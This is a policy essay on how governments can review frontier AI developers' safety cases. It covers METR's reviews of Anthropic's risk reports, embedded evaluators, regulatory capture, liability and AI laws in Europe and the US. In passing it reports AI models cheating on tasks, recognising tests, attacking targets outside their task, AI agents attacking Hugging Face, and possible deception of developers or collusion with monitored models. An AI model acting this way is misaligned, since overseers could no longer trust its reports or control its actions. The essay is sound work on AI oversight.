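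The inquiries also found weaknesses in how the FAA chose whom to trust. It had once appointed the manufacturer's engineers individually. Under a newer scheme, Boeing selected and managed them itself, so the FAA no longer judged even the people, which Downer thought it could do. When Boeing surveyed these engineers in 2016, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, according to the House committee. In 2020 Congress made the FAA responsible again for approving each engineer.

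The MCAS case suggests that trust in people works only while the regulator chooses them and they can safely bring it bad news. Officials working alone might still have missed the fault, since they might have known even less about MCAS than Boeing's own engineers did.

Trust is harder to justify for frontier AI. Downer's later book, *Rational Accidents* (2024), attributes the reliability of airliners largely to designs that change slowly and to long experience of what goes wrong with them. Frontier models change within months, and learning from experience could mean suffering a catastrophe. A regulator could still learn over time whom to believe by requiring every safety case to include predictions that might turn out false, such as which tasks the model will fail at over the next six months. It could check these predictions without understanding the model. METR complained that Anthropic's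 sabotage report contained few predictions of this kind.

### What METR saw, and where it disagreed

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports, which resemble safety cases because they argue that a risk is very low. These reviews are the best available test of premise 5 for AI. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both the full report and the version with passages removed for publication, and it broadly agreed with Anthropic.

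The second review, in March 2026, concerned sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning actions the model might take on its own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal critique by its staff, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR could also judge the five passages Anthropic had removed. It thought publishing them would have had some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk, though one contained some information that Anthropic could have released.

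METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed about how much of the evidence supported this. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into bad behaviour, and METR expected the model to recognise many of them as tests. METR also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do. It recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests.

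In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for the previous model. The comparison is rough because METR did not look for cheating in the same way in both models. But Anthropic's assessment had missed some low-level misbehaviour that METR knew about, and METR inferred that the assessment might have missed more.

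The third review, in May 2026, covered the staff survey, and METR found an error in how Anthropic had reported it. Of the 16 people surveyed, three first said that the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and two said that it already could. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also thought the survey might be biased towards reassuring answers, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. It saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

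METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but didn't think the report's evidence established this. It agreed because its own tests and several months of public use had produced no sign that the model could automate research in any important field.

These reviews partly support premise 5. A small outside team found flaws in both the reasoning and the facts, and Anthropic corrected some of them. Between 11 February and 3 March, Anthropic revised the sabotage report, removing two of the issues that METR called significant and six that it called minor.

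But METR's agreement depended partly on evidence that exists only after release. In both 2026 reviews, it gave weight to the public's use of Opus 4.6 without serious incidents. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have that evidence yet, and a model used only inside the company would never produce it. METR also left one important claim largely unexamined because it lacked expertise in subjects such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. The claim was that automation of AI research would give early warning of automation in other dangerous fields.

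Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both reviews but did not, and METR changed only the wording of one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. Because the company allowed the reviews to appear, the public learned that the arrangement had worked well.

### Governments' own reviewers

A government could hire people with similar skills. The three best-known government AI bodies started with very different resources. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute in 2023. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Also in 2024, the European Commission planned an AI Office with more than 140 staff, including technology specialists, lawyers, economists and administrative assistants.

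These initial budgets are a better guide to scale than to current funding. The whole American sum would have paid for less than three weeks of OpenAI's search of its old training runs. A government reviewer on such a budget could not repeat a developer's work and would have to choose a few checks carefully.

The main difficulty is finding people with recent experience of testing frontier models, whom the companies also want to hire. The number needed is a smaller obstacle. Six companies signed the White House accord on AI in September 2026, so a team of six at each would need only 36 people.

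Special access can help an outside body find problems in a model. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on its pre-release tests of a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of the company's safeguards switched off. In simulated exercises the model sometimes attacked targets outside its task. The safeguards would probably have kept an ordinary customer from finding this. However, the institute depended on OpenAI's co-operation and had no power to stop the release.

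Reviewers can sometimes check a claim without seeing the developer's secrets. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Both sides first approved the code. The encrypted questions and the model's weights then went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that neither side could look into, and the institute alone decrypted and graded the answers. Google therefore couldn't train the model on the questions, and the institute never saw the weights. But this method doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know how the developer trained the model or what the model did outside testing.

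### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Apollo Research, a British group that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It thought tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't test by sending questions to a model.

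Anthropic began first, saying in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, that it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval and that Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The veto in place in the spring no longer applies to METR, but SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit on a lower tier of the scheme, still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

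OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, and gave four groups different terms.

| Evaluator | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, for six people with company laptops and office space | Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture |
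| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, for six people over four months | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to, and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers that run only |
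| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate, during six weeks on site | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the groups OpenAI chose as evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators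 can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Access to employees' messages to one another matters more than it might seem. An evaluator with that access might have found OpenAI's internal account of the Medicare breach before the company told the Australian government, while one who could only ask approved people about approved subjects would have had to guess that the account existed.

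One clause in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly makes up for the restrictions. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. They address the problem of a developer that might have no evidence, because readers will know that OpenAI declined to confirm a point and can draw their own conclusions.

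A regulator with access to a developer's records also needs enough time to examine them. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent a total of six days at OpenAI. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

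Reviewers will probably have to use AI to read the records, since no team can read tens of petabytes itself. They should treat the AI's results as they would a developer's evidence, and check a random sample by hand. They should also use several different AI models, as METR recommended to Anthropic for its automated reviews, in case one misses something important or colludes with the model under review.

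### Capture and the loss of skill

Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator comes to act in the industry's interest. This can happen without corruption, because an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to annoy it, and people who work in the same office come to hold the same assumptions.

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly reassuring. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had failed to foresee it. His 2009 report found that staff were too deferential to the banks they watched. One staff member reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

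Money can also compromise an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for the work of Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against other significant commercial ties between evaluators and the companies they assess. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence, and it says they should hold no equity in the company. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for people who move between jobs.

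A regulator can also lose its competence while its staff remain independent. Suppose it never writes a standard or runs a test, and only reads what developers send. Its first staff may have tested models themselves, and can tell that 20 hours spent trying to draw out a dangerous ability was too little. Their successors have only seen cases in which developers claim 20 hours, so 20 hours looks normal to them. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. A reviewer who judges cases by the industry's habits will lower the standard when the industry does, and may never notice.

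Writing rules isn't a complete protection. Britain's factory inspectors had plenty of rules before 1974 and were still reluctant to prosecute. A regulator that writes detailed rules for AI would also have to get most of its information from the companies. Downer's argument also implies that a regulator that delegates has not necessarily been captured, since even an independent, well-funded one would have to delegate.

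Reviewers can keep their skill by testing models, as the AI Security Institute does without writing binding rules. Schuett and colleagues also propose that regulation become more specific over time, so a regulator might set detailed requirements for one well-understood danger while it reviews arguments about the rest. It would then have to decide what a good test looks like, at least in that area. Using more than one evaluator also helps, because differences between two reviews of the same case show the regulator which conclusions depend on judgement. At present METR is involved at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its mistakes could easily affect the assessment of both.

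### The least a reviewer needs

The sampling example shows the minimum access a reviewer needs. The reviewer must be able to sample from the developer's complete records of tests and training, not just from the safety case. It also needs access to the model, including versions from earlier in training and versions without safeguards, and conversations with employees the company did not choose. The developer must tell the reviewer when the model changes, and the reviewer must be free to say publicly what it was not allowed to see. Buhl and colleagues' condition of access to the model would meet only some of these requirements.

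A few staff who have recently tested frontier models themselves are more useful to a regulator than a large office without that experience. They need enough computing power to rerun the tests the argument depends on most, and specialists to consult on subjects such as biology, where METR had to stop. Someone also has to read the developer's records between releases, because the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's records at a time when the company had no release to justify.

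The hardest requirement is the power to refuse. METR could write that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, but the only result was a better report. A regulator with a veto would have temporarily blocked a model that METR itself thought safe enough. But Anthropic needed only three weeks to deal with eight of METR's objections to the sabotage report, so sending back a weak case may often cause only a short delay. Delays would be much longer when nobody knows how to meet an objection, such as the possibility that a model behaves well because it knows it is being tested, but those are also the cases in which the reviewer has the best reason to refuse.

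An optional power to request a review isn't enough. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was entitled to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. Review therefore has to happen by default, before the decision, with the release on hold until the reviewer has answered. If a government can't staff these reviews, it would do better to say openly that nobody has checked the case than to accept it, because official acceptance can discourage others from checking it.

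## Other answers to the same knowledge gap, and what AI laws require

A government that lacks the staff to review safety cases properly has other ways to cope with knowing less than the developer. It can make the developer pay for any harm, order it to write a safety plan, run its own tests on the model, or demand the raw data and analyse them. Regulators and courts in other industries have used all four for decades.

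### Making the developer pay for harm

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares two ways of controlling accidents. Under regulation, an authority tells firms beforehand which precautions to take. Under liability, firms choose their own precautions, and the people they harm can sue them. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm they do, whether their victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

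If firms know more than the regulator, that alone favours liability. A firm that expects to pay for accidents will use everything it knows to weigh each precaution against the harm it prevents, and a court needs no information until somebody is hurt. A regulator with poor information would ask too much of some firms and too little of others. Advocates of safety cases start from the same knowledge gap, but it leads most directly to liability, which doesn't require firms to write safety cases.

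The case for regulation is that firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or may never be sued for it. A firm with $1 billion will treat a $10 billion disaster as a $1 billion one, because it cannot lose more than it has. A firm whose victims are unlikely to trace the harm to it has even less reason to prevent it. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best.

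For example, suppose a developer that spends *x* million dollars on safety has a 1 in 100*x* chance of causing a disaster. Developer A's disaster would cost $100 million, while B's and C's would each cost $10 billion. C could pay for its disaster in full, but B has only $1 billion. The regulator knows all this except which developer is which, so it has to set the same minimum spending for everyone. If a disaster would cost *H* million dollars, safety spending plus average harm is *x* + *H* ÷ (100*x*), which is lowest when *x* = √*H* ÷ 10.

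| Arrangement ($ million) | A spends | B spends | C spends | Spending plus average harm, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator that knows who is who | 1 | 10 | 10 | 42.0 |
| Liability only | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 56.8 |
| One minimum standard only | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 49.1 |
| Liability and a minimum standard | 7.1 | 7.1 | 10 | 48.4 |

Under liability, B spends about a third of what it should, because it ignores losses it couldn't pay for. Under the minimum standard, A spends eight times what it should. With both, the regulator can lower the standard a little because it can rely on liability for C. The remaining $6.4 million difference between 48.4 and 42 is the cost of the regulator's ignorance. Safety cases could save at most that much in this example, so they are worthwhile only if they cost less to write and review.

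Liability is weak against the worst risks from frontier AI, since no company could pay for a catastrophe. Victims might also never find out whom to sue. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. Shavell's argument about knowledge also assumes that the firm knows something. On open questions, a developer facing liability still has to guess, and even a rich company will take too little care if it wrongly believes a risk is tiny. For ordinary losses, liability seems enough, and a safety case would add little.

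The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that a state senator introduced in February, would reduce liability in exchange for documents. A developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for "critical harms" from its model unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, so carelessness alone would not make it liable. On Shavell's reasoning this is a poor exchange, because the state would give up liability, the one instrument that works on the developer's private knowledge, for a document that the developer needed for protection from lawsuits.

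### Making the developer plan

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer favour making each firm analyse its own hazards and write a plan where firms differ and results are hard to measure. In one of their examples, American meat plants have to identify and control each point where contamination could get in, because inspectors cannot see bacteria on a carcass. Rules that specify equipment work well where firms are much alike, and rules that set a result, such as a limit on chimney emissions, work well where inspectors can measure it cheaply.

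Frontier AI fits this description. Nobody can measure a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers use different safety methods. But these conditions suit many kinds of planning duty, and a safety case is one of the most demanding. A government can require a firm only to write a plan, or also to follow it or have it approved. A 1989 Massachusetts law required factories to write plans for using fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to carry the plans out.

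Even a duty that weak may have some effect. Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in American states with and without planning laws of this kind and found that toxic releases fell faster where the laws applied, though the effect lasted only about six years. This gives some support to premise 3, since managers who had to write a plan apparently noticed savings they had missed. But a factory that uses less solvent also spends less on it, while a developer that discovers an expensive way to prevent a rare catastrophe saves nothing in most years. A planning duty without inspections would therefore probably have less effect on AI developers than it had on factories.

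### Testing by the state, and the medicines model

A government can also test models itself, as Britain's institute does. State testers do not have to trust the developer's account, and they can use secret knowledge about weapons that the developer lacks. But they see only what the model does during their tests, not how it was trained or how it behaves inside the company. They also have less experience with the model than its developer, so they may underestimate what it can do.

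American drug regulation combines the developer's tests with the regulator's analysis. The manufacturer pays for and runs the clinical trials, much as an AI company runs its own evaluations. It then sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its account of the data along with the data on individual patients, which the agency's statisticians analyze themselves. The company also has to submit each trial's plan before the trial begins, so the agency knows which trials exist. FDA inspectors can visit hospitals and compare the data with patients' records.

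The arthritis drug celecoxib shows what full trial data can add to a published article. In 2000 a medical journal published an analysis in which patients on celecoxib had fewer ulcers over six months than patients on older drugs. The two trials behind the article had lasted longer, and in the full results, which the FDA had, the advantage was no longer clear. Even if every figure in the article was accurate, a doctor who read it would have got the wrong impression.

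Erick Turner and colleagues measured the same effect in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that companies had registered with the FDA. The agency judged 38 of them (51 per cent) positive, and journals published 37 of those. The other 36 included 22 that never appeared in a journal, 11 that appeared in a form that suggested a good result, and 3 that appeared as failures. A doctor who read every published article would have counted 48 successes in 51 trials, or 94 per cent.

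The published articles resemble safety cases from developers who don't share their full log of tests. The FDA could correct for the missing trials because it had the whole list, and a reviewer of frontier AI needs a similar list to notice omitted tests. Kolt and colleagues similarly propose that AI developers send the government the code and data behind their safety evaluations. They point out that aviation regulators can already inspect new aircraft technology thoroughly and that financial regulators have privileged access to new products.

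Copying the medicines model for AI would be difficult. A standard FDA review takes about ten months, by which time a frontier developer may have replaced the model. Drug trials also produce similar kinds of data, so a statistician can move from one to the next, whereas each AI company designs its own tests. The FDA can reanalyse only the trials that somebody ran. Similarly, an AI regulator with every transcript would still not know how a model behaves in situations nobody has tried. Kolt and colleagues add that any government body that receives such material must be able to keep it secure, understand it, act on it and remain independent, which they describe as a new "muscle" for governments.

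The instruments draw on different kinds of knowledge. Whistleblower protection also belongs in the comparison, because an employee can report things that no document contains.

| Instrument | Internal evidence | Tacit knowledge | Discoverable facts | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | The developer uses it privately; a court may see it after harm | The developer uses it privately | Gives a reason to investigate, if the developer expects to pay | Makes the developer act on a guess |
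| Planning duty or safety case | Whatever the author cites | Its results only | Whatever the plan has to cover | Admitted uncertainty, if the author is candid |
| State testing | None | The testers' own | Whatever their tests can show | None |
| Compulsory data | Nearly all, if the law covers the logs | Very little | Only the tests that the developer ran | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Records that worried somebody | Employees' judgement | Suspicions worth testing | Employees' doubts |

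Requiring developers to hand over data is the best way to close the part of the knowledge gap caused by withheld records. It also makes the regulator less dependent on the developer's argument. The FDA, for example, reads a company's account of its drug but does not have to take it on trust. Safety cases are more useful when the evidence comes from many sources and somebody has to explain how it fits together, so a regulator would do best to have both the data and a safety case.

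### What the AI rules ask for

No AI law passed by late 2026 requires a safety case by name. The table covers the main rules in Europe and the United States, along with a voluntary accord and OpenAI's proposal for its own training runs.

| Rule | Who writes | Who must prove | Evidence the authority sees | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, with a report on each covered model | The developer must show how it complies; the Commission must establish a breach | The model report and samples of test results, with more on request | The EU's AI Office, and often outside evaluators | Fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
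| California, SB 53 | The developer | The state | Mostly summaries | No compulsory outside check | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The state | Mostly summaries, unless new rules add more | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | The developer; an auditor reports on compliance | The state | Summaries and a redacted audit report | An independent auditor whom the developer hires | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
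| White House accord (September 2026) | The companies | Nobody, in law | Nothing by right | An outside auditor and a board committee | None |
| OpenAI's proposal (September 2026) | The developer | The training team, to its own managers | Nothing by right | Senior managers | A manager's veto |

### The European model report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission can reject an argument with too little support. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, but only on whether the stricter rules apply. Under those rules, it must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

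The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that does not sign must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements.

Signatories promise to send the AI Office, part of the Commission, a report on each covered model when they put it on the market. The report must justify the claim that the model's risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those elements closely match what Buhl and colleagues call the objective, the argument, the evidence and the scope, so the model report is a safety case in most respects. But the AI Office does not have to accept the report before the developer puts the model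 on the market.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Random samples are much better than examples that the developer chose, but five is very few. If the model cheats in one run out of 100, there is a 95 per cent chance that it won't cheat in any of five random runs. The AI Office would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it cheat at least once.

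Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had stronger powers over these developers. It can request documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and call on the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, and also one that answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, which covers omissions as well as lies. But the Commission still has to know what to ask about, and it would have had no reason to ask OpenAI about the Medicare breach before anyone outside had heard of it.

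In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices meet both the European Code and the Californian law. The framework covers released models and, "in some cases", models OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. OpenAI says that its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires, so officials who read only the *Frontier Governance Framework* see part of what the company does.

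### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenues above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework that describes how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

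A company that departs from its own framework breaks the law, as offshore operators did under Cullen's regime if they departed from their safety cases. But in California nobody has to accept the framework first, so a company can protect itself by making vague commitments, like many of those Stelling and colleagues found.

The developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its risk assessments for models that stay inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is the only regular report on the models outsiders know least about. The Office has no right to see the assessments themselves. A developer that redacts a published document has to keep the full version for five years, so a court could still see it.

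SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The last category is deception, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

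The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. It might have fallen into the last category, because OpenAI's tests were meant to measure hacking skill and not deception, but a lawyer could argue either way. The Medicare breach is harder to fit into any category. Even if it counted, the 15 days for reporting it would have begun only when OpenAI discovered it, and the duty to report doesn't require a developer to look for incidents. The record of the breach may have gone unread for weeks.

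The largest possible fine, $1 million per violation, would pay for about two days of OpenAI's search through its old training runs, so a company trying only to avoid the fine would not search. Lawsuits, publicity and customers give companies stronger reasons to search, and so far these seem to have mattered more than the statute.

New York's RAISE Act, in its final form, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It adds an authority that can make rules, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Polk notes that this office and the state attorney general will each enforce parts of the Act.

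Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's complaint that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". New York's office can add detail later, as Schuett and colleagues recommend, without waiting for the legislature. It might, for example, specify what a risk assessment summary must contain, which would do more to narrow the knowledge gap than another framework would.

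Illinois went further on outside checks when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Cooley (2026) sees the law as a step from self-reported compliance to third-party verification. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read this material on site and may restrict note-taking.

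The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly means having a framework, following it and publishing the required documents. A developer with a poor framework could follow it exactly and pass. Audits of military safety cases had the same weakness. But the Illinois auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which might have revealed that nobody at OpenAI was responsible for reading old transcripts.

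The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access, they get the report "with redactions". Legislators exempted any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so they apparently expected the state to obtain one sometimes. Still, this is a strange answer to a regulator's lack of information, because a private firm knows more than the attorney general who has to enforce the law.

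Illinois set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours after a developer learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the penalties, which only the attorney general can seek. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the state can let developers satisfy some duties, including the audit, by complying with equivalent federal requirements.

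### Rules that require proof and rules that require a report

None of the three state laws requires a developer to prove that its model is safe. To win a penalty, the state has to show that the developer failed to produce a document or produced an inadequate one, made a materially false or misleading statement, failed to report an incident, or broke its own framework. If the evidence about a model's safety is evenly balanced, the model stays on the market.

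SB 53 excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The legislators did not specify who has to prove good faith. A court might well put that burden on the developer, because the developer knows what its staff believed when they wrote the statement. An English court did the same with landowners who claimed an exception for felling trees. The developer would have to prove only the narrow fact of good faith, and only after the state had proved that the statement was false.

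Europe divides the burden of proof between the developer and the Commission. The developer must justify its model's risks as acceptable and, if it has not signed the Code, show that it complies. But it does not need permission to release the model, and the Commission must establish a breach before imposing a fine. Anthropic's draft federal bill puts the burden more clearly on the government, which would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model.

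The laws have mostly adopted the part of the safety case argument that says developers should write the documents because they have the information. The burden of proof has stayed largely with governments, which have the least information. Legislators may have good reasons for this, including the fear of stopping useful models on the basis of speculation, but the knowledge gap is not a reason to leave the burden with governments.

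### Protecting employees who speak up

SB 53 puts a burden of proof on developers in lawsuits over retaliation. If a developer dismisses a tester who warned the attorney general about a model, the tester first has to show that, more likely than not, her warning contributed to the dismissal. The developer then has to show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The reason for a dismissal is one of the narrow facts for which superior knowledge is a good reason to shift the burden, because the company knows why it dismissed her.

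Even with disclosure laws, officials do not know what to ask for, and whistleblowers can tell them. A tester can tell the attorney general that a certain evaluation exists and went badly, and the attorney general can then demand the record. The tester can also pass on a judgement that would never appear in a summary, such as her belief that the company's tests are too easy.

California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It applies to their warnings about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and about breaches of the Act. An engineer who works only on making models faster and notices something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. But the frontier laws forbid so little that a model can be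 dangerous without anyone having broken them. An outside evaluator who works in the company's offices is not its employee, and also seems to fall outside the new protection.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must tell the employee every month what has happened to the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. After the Medicare breach, an employee who thought OpenAI's response inadequate could have used such a channel to reach the board. But the channel works only if somebody notices a problem.

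Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties for whistleblowers among the distinctive features of the Illinois law. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act. Under it, if a worker reports a breach and then suffers harm, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves that it had other justified grounds.

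### The White House accord and OpenAI's proposals

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. The auditor resembles the one in Illinois, but the accord has no legal force, so a company could dismiss the auditor or hide documents from it without breaking the law.

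OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published a day earlier, argues that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is more ambitious in one respect than the state laws, which require public reports when a company releases a model. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose during development, so a duty during training would have come at the right time.

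The Indian Express notes that the proposal covers neither internal nor external deployment. OpenAI also does not say who should impose the requirements, and in its own version the documents' readers are its managers. Two measures in the guidelines would help an outside reviewer. Developers would keep transcripts of what agents did in storage that nobody can later alter, and would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, stopping work if the rate passed a set limit. A reviewer with access to those transcripts could draw a random sample and trust it. The proposal gives no outsider that access, though OpenAI has since agreed to let METR see transcripts from its largest run.

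In November, OpenAI said it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of its systems. An evaluator could check these specific claims, unlike a general statement that the company takes containment seriously.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman's later proposal comes closest to giving companies the burden of proof, since they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes each capability limit. InfoCom reports that Altman and Brockman want to set the limits mainly by perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text (lower is better). At the first limit, the company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing, which OpenAI has found harder as its models improve.

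Perplexity is an awkward trigger for a duty meant to make up for a knowledge gap, because the developer itself would report whether the duty applied. OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, and nobody outside can verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are also hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. California's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is a much cruder guide to danger, but the California Legislature told officials to review that definition every year and to aim for one that people other than the developer can verify.
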